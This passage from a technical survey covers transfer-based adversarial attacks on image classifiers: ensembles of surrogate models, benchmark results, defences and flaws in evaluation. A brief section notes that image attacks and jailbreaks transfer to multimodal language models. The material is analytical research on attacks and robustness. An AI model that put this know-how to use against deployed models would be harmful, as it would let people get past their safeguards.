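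They make this precise by writing the gradient as a signal plus random noise. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the signal's squared length to that of the noise, $c$ the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and $k$ the factor by which resizing and averaging multiply the noise relative to the signal. Their condition for resizing to improve the gradient's alignment with the signal can then be written as

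$$\rho < \frac{c^2 - k}{1 - c^2} .$$

For example, if $c = 0.95$ and $k = 0.1$, resizing helps when $\rho$ is below 8.2. The measured $\rho$ was 1.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37 for the adversarially trained one.

Measurements on 15 networks mostly support the explanation. Averaging over 20 resized copies reduced the variance of the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient to 6% of its original value but increased the robust one's to 138%, because the random resizing added more variation than it removed. In both networks, the averaged gradient differed from the original by about the same relative amount. All six ordinary networks and eight of the nine robust ones followed this pattern. The exception was the robust network trained with a budget of 8/255. Its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's, so resizing should have helped, but it reduced transfer by 6.6 points. A version of the formula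 fitted to real gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect for only two of seven new surrogates. The trade-off reasonably explains the difference between the two groups, but it leaves out something that matters for individual networks.

Since MI-FGSM takes sign steps, a natural measure of alignment is the share of pixel values where the surrogate's and the victim's gradients have the same sign. Jiang and Chen measured the cosine between the two lists of signs, which rises by 0.02 for each additional percentage point of agreement. At the original image, resizing raised this cosine by 0.0053 for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 0.0004 for the robust ones. On a 224 × 224 colour image, this is about 400 more matching signs for the ordinary surrogate and 30 fewer for the robust ones.

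These changes have the same signs as the changes in success, but the second is far too small to explain a loss of 10 points. Only two of the nine pairs of robust surrogates and victims showed a change clearly different from zero. Jiang and Chen don't offer it as an explanation.

Agreement over the whole attack is more informative. For all eight pairs tested, agreement averaged over all ten steps rose where resizing improved transfer and fell where resizing made it worse. For single images, the typical correlation between this average and whether resizing changed the outcome was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For agreement at the original image, there was practically no correlation.

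Jiang and Chen propose deciding whether to resize by comparing the surrogate's gradient at an image with its gradients at five points within 1/255 of it. If the average cosine exceeds 0.92, the attacker does not resize. With the threshold fixed in advance, this rule correctly predicted whether resizing would help or hurt for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100, where resizing had hardly any effect. Across 27 combinations of network and dataset, the rule was right 21 times. Checking whether the surrogate had been adversarially trained was right equally often, so the gradient comparison is mainly useful for networks whose training history is unknown.

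## What does attacking several networks at once add?

Input transformations only imitate a change of network. An ensemble attack combines the gradients of several surrogate models, so the peculiarities of any one model have less influence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* because, in their tests with five ImageNet networks, targeted examples built on one network often made another choose a wrong label, but almost never the one the attack was aiming for. With an ensemble, a large proportion of the targeted examples transferred. Some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data the researchers did not know.

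### Three ways to combine the networks

Suppose the attacker has $K$ surrogates with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, usually $1/K$ each. Network $k$ computes raw scores for all the labels, called logits and written $l_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_k$. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes out their targeted objective, which also penalises the distance from the original image. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with averaging the losses and averaging the logits:

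$$J_{prob} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y|x), \qquad J_{loss} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y|x), \qquad J_{logit} = -\log \mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big) .$$

The three rules differ in how much each network influences the step. Suppose there are only two labels. Network A still gives the true label a probability of 99%, while network B is already fooled and gives it 10%. An untargeted attack should concentrate on A. But if we average the losses, a change in B's logits counts 90 times as much as the same change in A's, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero when a network is confident and right. If we average the probabilities, B counts about 9 times as much. If we average the logits, the two networks count equally.

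Dong and colleagues' results fit this calculation. They held out each of four networks in turn, built untargeted examples on the other three, and tested them on the held-out network. The averages below come from their figures.

| What the attack averages | I-FGSM, attacked networks (%) | I-FGSM, unseen network (%) | MI-FGSM, unseen network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 99.7 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Probabilities | 96.9 | 50.8 | 75.4 |
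| Losses | 95.5 | 49.8 | 72.6 |

Averaging the losses does worst even on the attacked networks, as we would expect if the attack puts too little weight on the networks it hasn't yet fooled. The order might differ for targeted attacks, where the loss is large for networks that don't yet output the intended label. Averaging the losses then concentrates the attack on those networks.

All three rules beat attacking a single surrogate. Even if the attacker could pick the best of the three surrogates for each victim, MI-FGSM would succeed on about 59% of images on average, compared with 78.8% for the ensemble with averaged logits. Dong and colleagues won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS competition with ensembles of this kind.

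### What the sign does when surrogates disagree

Whichever rule the attacker chooses, the attack combines the networks' gradients before taking the sign. Where two gradients point in opposite directions, they largely cancel, but the sign function turns the small remainder into a full-sized move. Here is an example with two surrogates and three pixel values. The rescaled step is the average gradient, scaled so that its largest move is $\varepsilon$.

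| Pixel value | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Average | Sign step | Rescaled step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +0.05 | $+\varepsilon$ | $+0.17\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.30 | $+\varepsilon$ | $+\varepsilon$ |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.05 | $+\varepsilon$ | $+0.17\varepsilon$ |

To first order, the sign step raises A's loss by $0.90\varepsilon$ and lowers B's by $0.10\varepsilon$, while the rescaled step raises A's loss by $0.48\varepsilon$ and B's by $0.15\varepsilon$. The sign step has the larger average gain ($0.40\varepsilon$ compared with $0.32\varepsilon$), as it must under an $L_\infty$ limit, but only the rescaled step raises both losses. An attacker who needs to fool an unknown victim might accept the lower average, since the victim could resemble B. The attacker can also use disagreement between surrogates to identify which signs are uncertain, which is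 impossible with a single gradient.

When the limit is on Euclidean length, using the gradient's magnitude as well as its sign improves transfer. Dong and colleagues attacked each of three adversarially trained networks with one-step examples built on six others. The sign step and the step along the gradient had the same $L_2$ length, $16\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pixel values. On average across the three networks, the sign step succeeded on 12.3% of images and the gradient step on 35.1%. Liu and colleagues also found, with single surrogates, that gradient steps transferred better than sign steps when both changed the pixel values by about 23 (root mean square). These results don't carry over to the usual ImageNet test, which limits the change in each pixel value to 16, because gradient steps this long change some values by far more.

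### How much should extra surrogates help?

We can estimate the benefit from gradient alignment. Suppose that all the surrogates' gradients are equally long, that any two of them have a cosine of $c$, and that each has a cosine of $c'$ with the victim's gradient. The average of $K$ gradients then has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

$$\cos\theta_K = \frac{c'}{\sqrt{\big(1 + (K-1)\,c\big)/K}} .$$

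Under MI-FGSM, the measured similarity averaged 0.024 between surrogates and unseen models and 0.185 among the surrogates. The table uses $c' = 0.024$ throughout and compares surrogates that are no more similar to each other than to the victim with surrogates that have the measured similarity of 0.185.

| Number of surrogates | Cosine if $c = 0.024$ | Cosine if $c = 0.185$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
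| 4 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| 64 | 0.121 | 0.054 |
| No limit | 0.155 | 0.056 |

Averaging the surrogates' gradients removes what is specific to each network, so the cosine between the average and the victim's gradient rises towards a limit set by the component that all the networks share. If the surrogates share peculiarities that the victim lacks, averaging cannot remove them, and adding more than a few networks brings little further benefit. This is a reason to choose surrogates that differ from one another.

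Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a more general theory. They treat the victim as a random draw from a distribution of networks and write $L(x)$ for the average loss over that distribution. If $x^*$ is the image with the highest average loss within an $L_2$ budget, the transferability error of an adversarial example $x$ is $L(x^*) - L(x)$. For two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, and the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$, they split this error into

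$$L(x^*) - L(x) = L(x^*) - \big(\bar f(x) - y\big)^2 - \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big] ,$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the networks' average output. They call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity, and conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. They prove a similar result for several classes with another loss, the KL divergence.

The equation is correct, but the advice about diversity doesn't follow from it. The variance measures how much possible victims disagree about the finished example, not how much the attacker's chosen surrogates differ. A high variance can also be a bad sign for the attacker. Suppose every network outputs exactly +1 or −1, and the example fools a share $q$ of them. The vulnerability is then $4q^2$ and the variance $4q - 4q^2$, which add up to $4q$. The variance is highest when the example fools half of the networks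 and zero when it fools them all.

This may explain why, in Yao and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of small clothing pictures), the variance rose and then fell during the attack while the success rate kept rising. The variance was also about ten times smaller than the loss, so it contributed little whether it rose or fell.

They also prove an upper bound on the error. It holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the loss never exceeds $\beta$:

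$$L(x^*) - L(x) \le 4R_K + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{K} \ln \frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\, H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}} .$$

$R_K$ measures how flexibly a change of input can alter the surrogates' losses. For simple fully connected networks, the bound on $R_K$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ and is lower for networks with smaller weights. $H_\alpha$ measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent. The constant $\alpha$ can be any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The overall bound is an advance because it does not require independent surrogates, and networks trained for the same task are not independent. In its basic form, it assumes that the victim comes from the same distribution as the surrogates.

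The bound supports using more surrogates, and ones that are simpler and less dependent on each other, but it is too loose to predict a success rate. The loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, so the error can't exceed $\beta$. Yet with independent surrogates and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound's square-root term alone stays above $\beta$ until the attacker has more than 91 surrogates. Yao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with up to 18 surrogates at a time, all small networks with one to three hidden or convolutional layers. Success did increase with the number of surrogates on all three datasets, including CIFAR-10.

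### Attacks that go beyond plain averaging

According to *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), just merging the models' outputs ignores how much their gradients vary, which can leave the attack stuck in a local optimum. Several methods try to correct this.

SVRE borrows a variance-reduction technique from training. At each step, it computes the average gradient $\bar g$ of all the surrogates at the current image $x$. It then makes a series of small trial moves. For each one, it picks a surrogate $k$ at random and uses

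$$\nabla J_k(x') - \big(\nabla J_k(x) - \bar g\big) ,$$

where $x'$ is the image after the trial moves so far. The bracket is the amount by which surrogate $k$ differed from the average at the start, so subtracting it removes most of that network's peculiarity. The accumulated result of the trial moves then determines the real step. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), the attack beat plain averaging on adversarially trained victims, with the largest improvement, 17.3%, in combination with TIM's blurring of the gradient. The trial moves require extra gradients, however.

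AdaEA still averages across the surrogates, but it adjusts each one's weight during the attack and reduces the disparity between their gradients. SMER builds perturbations on the surrogates one at a time and uses reinforcement learning to learn their weights.

The common-weakness attack (CWA) looks for an image that lies close to an optimum of every surrogate, in a region where the losses are flat. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (a different team from the one of 2016), write its objective for a targeted attack as

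$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_k(p_k) + \tfrac12 (x-p_k)^\top H_k\,(x-p_k)\Big] .$$

Here $p_k$ is the optimum of surrogate $k$ nearest to $x$, and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $p_k$. The second term is small if $x$ is near $p_k$ or if the loss around $p_k$ is flat. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, the source of the cosines above, introduced CWA, which uses a version of sharpness-aware minimisation to find flatter optima and encourages the surrogates' gradients to align so that $x$ ends up closer to each $p_k$. CWA raised the cosine with unseen models only to 0.032.

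More Bayesian Attack (MBA) creates extra surrogates rather than changing how existing ones are combined. It fine-tunes a network once to estimate a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that fit the training data. It then samples several sets of weights from it and maximises the average loss across them. This takes far less computation than training each network separately.

### Ensemble scores in the 2026 benchmark

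Wang and colleagues list four surrogates for their ensemble attacks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Their published averages include the success rates on all four, so nearly a third of each average comes from white-box success. The last column gives the averages without these four networks, calculated from the published figures.

| Attack | Published average, 13 models (%) | Average of the 9 unseen models (%) |
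|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| Plain averaging | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 |

Plain averaging gains 24.5 percentage points over a single surrogate on the same nine models. The gain varies widely between victims. It is 45.1 points on HGD, which removes noise before classifying the image, and 41.3 on Visformer, a vision transformer. It is only 2.8 points on the adversarially trained model and 4.0 on randomised smoothing.

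In Wang and colleagues' results, SVRE, CWA and SMER do worse than plain averaging, both in the published averages and on unseen models. AdaEA does better, but its lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that all four attacks outperform plain averaging. CWA fools even one of its own surrogates, ResNet-50, on only 87.1% of images, so its settings may not suit a ten-step untargeted attack.

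MBA is the only method with a clear lead, but it may not have used the same surrogates as the others. According to the table's caption, every attack used all four networks, but Wang and colleagues describe MBA as sampling from the posterior of one surrogate. The caption is evidently wrong for at least one other row, because Ghost Networks, which randomly changes the layers of a single surrogate to make variants of it, fools Inception-v3 on only 51.6% of images, far too few for a network under direct attack. MBA's 96.5% on Inception-v3 could come from using either one surrogate or all four. If MBA used only ResNet-50, it averages 71.9% on the twelve networks it had not seen, the same as BSR, which rearranges and rotates parts of the image. That would be an impressive result for sampling weights, but it would provide no evidence about how to combine different architectures.

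Using a better single surrogate can also help more than adding three ordinary ones. Plain averaging over four networks scores 52.2% on the same nine models, while DRA, which fine-tunes ResNet-50 to match the data distribution, averages 82.2%. GRA, which samples neighbouring inputs on an unmodified ResNet-50, reaches 59.5%, but it needs 210 gradients per image and plain averaging needs 40. VMI-FGSM also needs 210 gradients and scores 43.4%, less than plain averaging. Ensembles therefore use computation efficiently if the attacker already has the networks.

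### Rescaled steps with four surrogates

Han and colleagues used S-FGRM to attack an ensemble of four ordinary networks with averaged logits. S-FGRM samples a chain of neighbours and rescales the step by the logarithm of the gradient. On one adversarially trained Inception-v3, it succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for MI-FGSM. When both attacks also used DIM, TIM and SIM, the gap was smaller, with 97.2% for S-FGRM and 91.6% for MI-FGSM.

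The next table compares these results with the single-surrogate ones. All the averages are calculated from Han and colleagues' figures and cover the same three adversarially trained victims. Those in the single-surrogate column also cover the four surrogates.

| Attack | One surrogate (%) | Four surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 14.9 | 39.6 |
| S-FGRM with momentum | 49.5 | 83.9 |
| MI-FGSM with transformations | 67.5 | 89.3 |
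| S-FGRM with momentum and transformations | 86.4 | 96.2 |

With four surrogates, S-FGRM's success rate is 44.3 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's without transformations and 6.9 points higher with them. Much of that difference is a ceiling effect, since MI-FGSM has fewer failures left to eliminate when transformations are used. S-FGRM eliminates 73% of those failures without transformations and 64% with them, a much smaller drop in benefit.

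The baseline with transformations is reliable. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports success rates of 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% for the same attack on the same victims, all within 0.3 points of Han and colleagues' values.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the step rule, because S-FGRM computes 13 gradients for every one that MI-FGSM computes. In the single-surrogate tests with transformations, rescaling accounted for 2.1 of the 18.9 points gained on adversarially trained victims. If the proportions are similar with four surrogates, rescaling contributes less than 1 of the 6.9 points. Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks on ensembles of three networks are a fairer test, because both methods computed the same number of gradients. In those attacks, the staircase rule added almost nothing to MI-FGSM.

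Against nine other defences, adding surrogates also raised the success rate more than sampling and rescaling did, and it took less computation. MI-FGSM with transformations had an average success rate of 55.5% when Inception-v3 was the only surrogate. S-FGRM, which adds the sampling and rescaling, raised that to 74.0% but needed 13 times as many gradients. Using four surrogates instead raised it to 82.9% with four times as many gradients as the single-surrogate baseline. Combining the two methods raised it to 91.1%.

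### From four surrogates to sixty-four

Liu and colleagues tested whether the gains continue with far larger ensembles. They collected 64 pretrained networks of many designs and drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 of them. They then ran 40-step targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 on 100 images and five target labels, and tested the results on seven other networks. The success rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = a \log K + C ,$$

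so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. The slope $a$ depended on the victim's architecture, and $C$ also on the target label and the attack's settings. Small ensembles gave erratic results because much depended on which networks happened to be in them. The same pattern held for defended victims. Larger ensembles of ordinary networks raised success by more than 70% on HGD, 30% on DiffPure and 20% on adversarially trained models.

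The formula can hold only over a limited range, because success rates can't exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend in untargeted attacks, because success would otherwise have quickly reached its maximum. The cosine calculation is consistent with this limit. If the surrogates are no more similar to each other than to the victim, the cosine rises by roughly similar amounts each time their number quadruples, up to 64, and then levels off.

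Liu and colleagues prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution as the victims, the ensemble's best image approaches the best image for all networks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the gap in loss shrinks as $1/K$. They acknowledge that real pretrained networks don't meet this assumption and that their theorem doesn't directly explain the logarithmic trend. The theorem's normal approximation also requires the best image to lie inside the budget, but under an $L_\infty$ limit many pixel values usually end up at the edge.

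The trend was clear only for attacks such as SVRE and CWA, which reduce the variance between gradients or align them. MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but did worse. Liu and colleagues blame gradient conflict, meaning that the networks' gradients cancel until the average is close to zero and the attack stops making progress. They measured this shrinkage for ensembles of up to 30 networks. But MI-FGSM takes sign steps, so a shorter gradient doesn't shorten the step. Cancellation also removes what is specific to each network. With pairwise cosines of 0.024, the average of 30 gradients is only 24% as long as a single one, yet it points closer to the victim's gradient. More likely, many of the small components left after averaging change sign from step to step, so the full-sized moves they cause undo one another. Running the same ensembles with a rescaled step instead of a sign step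 would test this, since small components would then cause only small moves.

CWA did well here but scored poorly in the 2026 benchmark. The two tests differ in the attacker's goal and in the number of surrogates and steps. Liu and colleagues also combined CWA with SSM, which randomly changes the image's frequencies. Adding SSM raised CWA's average success from 53% to 67% on three victims and two target labels, so even ensemble attacks can benefit from transforming the image.

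An attacker who can query the victim needs fewer surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that uses the victim's answers to adjust its perturbation. With 10 surrogates, 98% of its targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121 succeeded, and the success rate rose as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 surrogates. The attacker learns from the queries which combination of surrogates works on that victim, rather than having to guess as in a pure transfer attack.

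## How far do the ImageNet results hold for newer networks and defences?

Researchers developed most transfer attacks against older convolutional networks, and the simpler attacks do much worse against newer networks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI-FGSM examples built on a ResNet-50 fool the three unseen convolutional networks on an average of 49.6% of images, but the four vision transformers on only 22.8%. The gap is smaller for stronger attacks: MEF, which searches for flat maxima, averages 93.6% and 81.6% respectively, and OPS, which combines noise with transformations, averages 98.7% and 94.8%.

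### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each early layer combines only neighbouring pixels. A ViT uses attention, which lets every patch of the image exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on. The two designs probably respond to different fine detail, and much of the surrogate-specific part of a gradient lies in fine detail.

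The other three transformers use design features from convolutional networks. PiT shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, Visformer starts with convolutions, and Swin limits attention to small windows. MI-FGSM fools ViT on 14.5% of images but these three on 22.5%, 26.2% and 28.1%. This fits the architectural explanation, but the networks were also trained differently.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested a wider range of networks. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, has 5,000 ImageNet images that all the victims classify correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They ran the same attack on a ResNet-50 and on a ViT. The attack, SGM, gives more weight to the gradient that flows through a network's skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. These averages come from their figures:

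| Surrogate | VGG-19 and Inception-v3 (%) | EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt (%) | DeiT, BEiT and Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.7 | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| ViT | 67.6 | 64.6 | 77.5 |

EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt are convolutional, yet examples built on the ResNet-50 fool them far less often than the two older networks. Part of the apparent gap between convolutional networks and transformers is therefore a gap between old and new networks. Training also matters, because the ResNet-50 examples fool BEiT on 63.2% of images and ViT on 51.7%, even though the two have the same architecture in this test.

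### Attacks built on a transformer

Examples built on the ViT transfer more evenly across convolutional networks and transformers. The 2026 benchmark shows the same pattern for attacks designed for transformers. TGR, which scales down the gradient inside the ViT's layers and removes its most extreme entries, averages 68.9% on the four convolutional networks and 68.5% on the other three transformers. LL2S, which randomly thins out and rearranges the ViT's attention, averages 84.3% and 85.8% on the same two groups. BPA, which instead uses a ResNet-50 and repairs the gradients that its layers cut off, averages 92.1% on the unseen convolutional networks but 63.5% on the same three transformers.

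Li and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that transformers generally make better surrogates. When they ran one strong combination of transformations and momentum on ten surrogates, the ViT was the best, with an average success rate of 67.3% on the other nine networks. But ConvNeXt reached 66.4% and ResNet-50 64.3%, ahead of two of the four transformers. Inception-v3 was the worst, with 41.4%. Many of the tests of rescaled steps used Inception-v3 as a surrogate, so their success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with a better one.

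### Five defences in the benchmark

The table shows how often each defended model in the 2026 benchmark misclassifies examples built on ResNet-50. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to match the data distribution.

| Defence | I-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM (%) | MEF (%) | DRA (%) | OPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 70.8 | 60.9 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 98.1 |
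| NRP | 42.3 | 58.5 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 27.4 | 41.2 | 85.7 | 69.4 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 75.3 | 88.9 |

To interpret the first row, we need to know how often the adversarially trained model misclassifies unaltered images. Wang and colleagues don't report this, but we can estimate it from their scores. The lowest error rate under any untargeted attack is 38.4%, and most weak attacks give error rates around 40%, whether they fool VGG-16 often or rarely. The error rate on unaltered images is therefore probably just below 40%. It could be a few points lower if almost any perturbation of this size causes some errors.

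Let $s$ be the error rate under attack and $e$ the error rate on clean images. If the model stays wrong on the images it already misclassified, the attack has fooled it on a share

$$r = \frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

of the images it originally got right. With $e = 38.4\%$, this share is 3.6% for MI-FGSM, 14.9% for MEF, 36.5% for OPS and 52.6% for DRA. With $e = 35\%$, MI-FGSM's share would be 8.6% and DRA's 55.1%. MI-FGSM's published 40.6% is thus almost entirely ordinary error, whereas DRA does real damage.

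The denoising defence HGD trains a network to remove perturbations so that the classifier's internal features match those of the clean image. It stops most MI-FGSM examples but almost no OPS examples. A denoiser learns to remove perturbations like those in its training data, so it may fail to remove the coarser patterns that newer attacks produce.

NRP also cleans the image with a trained network, but I-FGSM examples fool it more often than they fool any undefended network except the surrogate. This may be because the classifier behind NRP resembles ResNet-50 and NRP removes only part of the perturbation. Damage from the cleaning itself is a less likely cause. The model misclassifies only 15.3% of the examples from another attack, DSVA, so the cleaning can't do much damage in general.

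**Randomised smoothing** takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and guarantees that the vote won't change within a certain $L_2$ distance of the image, typically at most a few units. A full sign step at the benchmark's budget has an $L_2$ length of 24.3, so the attacks don't contradict the guarantee. As with adversarial training, much of the error under weak attacks is probably ordinary error, which is about 26% for this defence.

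DiffPure, a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model, beat adversarial training in its original white-box tests. But *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks on 11 defences and found DiffPure surprisingly vulnerable to transfer attacks whose perturbations resemble meaningful image content. The 2026 scores are consistent with this. White-box tests may have made DiffPure look stronger than it is, because it is hard to compute a useful gradient through its long random purification process. A transfer attacker avoids this problem by computing the gradient on an undefended surrogate.

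No defence is best against every attack. DiffPure has the second-lowest error rate under I-FGSM and the lowest under MI-FGSM, but under OPS it makes far more errors than the adversarially trained model. Zhao and colleagues also found that how well a defence compares with others depends on the attack. They suggest that a defence can overfit to attacks like those used to design it.

### Older defences

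Han and colleagues tested S-FGRM on nine defences in 2023. With momentum, input transformations and four surrogates, it fooled six of them on at least 94.5% of images. The six included JPEG compression, random resizing with padding, and HGD, which won the defence contest at NIPS 2017. Success rates were lower against colour-level reduction (86.2%), NRP (87.5%) and randomised smoothing (70.0%). OPS has since achieved similar results on HGD, NRP and randomised smoothing with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

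The 2023 tests included neither DiffPure nor a model like the benchmark's adversarially trained one. Their three "adversarially trained" victims had learned from adversarial examples built on other networks in a single step, a much weaker form of training. S-FGRM with transformations and four surrogates fooled these victims on 96.2% of images on average, whereas even DRA probably fools the benchmark's model on only about half of the images that the model would otherwise classify correctly. A high success rate on the older victims therefore doesn't show that an attack defeats current adversarial training.

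### Targeted transfer

The median published average among the 25 targeted results in the 2026 benchmark is 23.2%. The highest is 56.6%, for L2T, which learns combinations of transformations. Excluding the surrogate lowers L2T's average to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere, an attack that plants the target in many regions of the image, as the state of the art, but its published average is 41.3%.

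Even L2T's average includes both very high and very low success rates. L2T produces the attacker's chosen label on 93.6% of images against Visformer and 86.8% against HGD, but on only 2.9% against DiffPure, 0.2% against the adversarially trained model and none against randomised smoothing. Ordinary classification errors hardly affect these figures, because a misclassified clean image rarely receives the attacker's label.

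The targeted success rates reported for OPS, 45.2% on the adversarially trained model and 39.1% on DiffPure, are hard to believe. OPS reaches the chosen label on only 19.7% of images against undefended VGG-16, and other attacks have very low success rates against the same two defences. The OPS figures look more like the rate of any wrong label. If so, the published OPS average of 37.7% is too high. OPS averages 23.7% on the seven undefended unseen networks.

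Ensemble attacks also succeed much less often when they aim for a chosen label. Plain averaging over four convolutional networks fools the other nine models on 52.2% of images in the untargeted test, but produces the chosen label on only 0.3% in the targeted test.

One reason is the usual loss. For a target label $t$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for that label. If $l_j$ is the raw score, or logit, for label $j$, the gradient is

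$$\nabla J = -(1-p_t)\,\nabla l_t + \sum_{j \ne t} p_j \nabla l_j .$$

The other labels' probabilities add up to $1-p_t$, so the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the target. In an attack that adds up raw gradients, later steps contribute almost nothing, and the early steps largely determine the direction. The gradient of the logit loss, $-l_t$, has no $1-p_t$ factor, so each of the 300 steps can keep raising the target's score long after the surrogate has been fooled. This moves the image further past the surrogate's boundary and gives it a better chance of fooling a victim whose boundary lies elsewhere.

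MI-FGSM normalises each gradient, so the shrinkage matters less there. But the gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy works partly by lowering the scores of the surrogate's strongest rival labels, which may not be the victim's strongest rivals, whereas the logit loss only raises the target's score.

In the benchmark, the logit attack has a published average success rate of 14.8%, partly because it succeeds on only 57.2% of images against its own surrogate. On the twelve unseen models it averages 11.2%. Po+Trip, an older attack with a different loss, succeeds on every image against the surrogate but averages 4.3% on the unseen models. The benchmark lists no cross-entropy attack with otherwise identical settings, so we can't use it to measure how much the logit loss itself adds.

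### Transfer to multimodal models

Many multimodal language models reuse publicly available image networks, so they may inherit those networks' weaknesses. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, report that earlier targeted attacks had limited effect on closed commercial models. Their own attack does better on both open and closed models. Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that image jailbreaks transferred between multimodal language models that represented images similarly. Success rates in these studies aren't comparable with those on ImageNet, because the attacked model produces free text and someone has to judge whether it matches the attacker's target.

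### Weak baselines and untuned settings

Many published gains come from comparing a new attack with a baseline that computes fewer gradients. Li and colleagues checked three attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image, one of which was variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM. For each attack, they built a plain baseline that used the same kind of alteration and the same number of gradients per step. Each baseline transferred better than the attack it was matched to. The gains apparently came from the averaging rather than from the more elaborate idea that each paper proposed.

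Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about input transformations. When each attack used the same number of copies, DIM's random resizing and padding beat every later transformation attack they tested, including TIM, SIM and Admix. They tested no attacks published after 2021. In the 2026 benchmark, newer methods such as BSR and L2T beat the version of DIM that uses several copies, but they may have computed more gradients.

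A weak starting point can also make a method look useful when it isn't. Li and colleagues tested several methods first with plain I-FGSM and then with a stronger attack that combines momentum, resizing, shifting, noise and randomly dropped patches of the perturbation. The table shows average success rates on nine victims with ResNet-50 as the architecture of the surrogate, calculated from their figures:

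| Added method | With I-FGSM (%) | With the stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| NAA (attacks internal features) | 29.7 | 62.0 |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| DRA | 51.5 | 48.9 |
| More Bayesian Attack | 36.6 | 72.9 |

All four methods help a great deal with I-FGSM, but only the Bayesian method still does with the stronger attack. DRA and adversarial training make the surrogate smoother, and Jiang and Chen's results on resizing suggest why smooth surrogates might gain little from transformations. The table also gives reason to doubt DRA's large lead in the 2026 benchmark, which tests it with MI-FGSM and no transformations.

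The choice of momentum hardly mattered in the stronger attack, where three variants differed by only 0.04 percentage points when averaged over all ten surrogates. Adding SIM's brightness scaling or Admix to the combination made it slightly worse, although each improves MI-FGSM on its own. Li and colleagues suspect the combined changes made the images too unlike ordinary photographs. They didn't tune the combinations, so better settings might reverse the result.

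Settings can decide a comparison even when the attacks use the same number of gradients. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks can get worse with more steps, so a test at ten steps may rank them differently from a test at 50. They recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image-recognition services and warned that its conclusions about attacks hold only for the settings it chose. A fair test would tune every attack equally, on images and victim models that don't appear in the final comparison. Li and colleagues came close. They tuned on 500 separate images, and their main conclusions held when they added 15 new victims.

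### What a success rate leaves out

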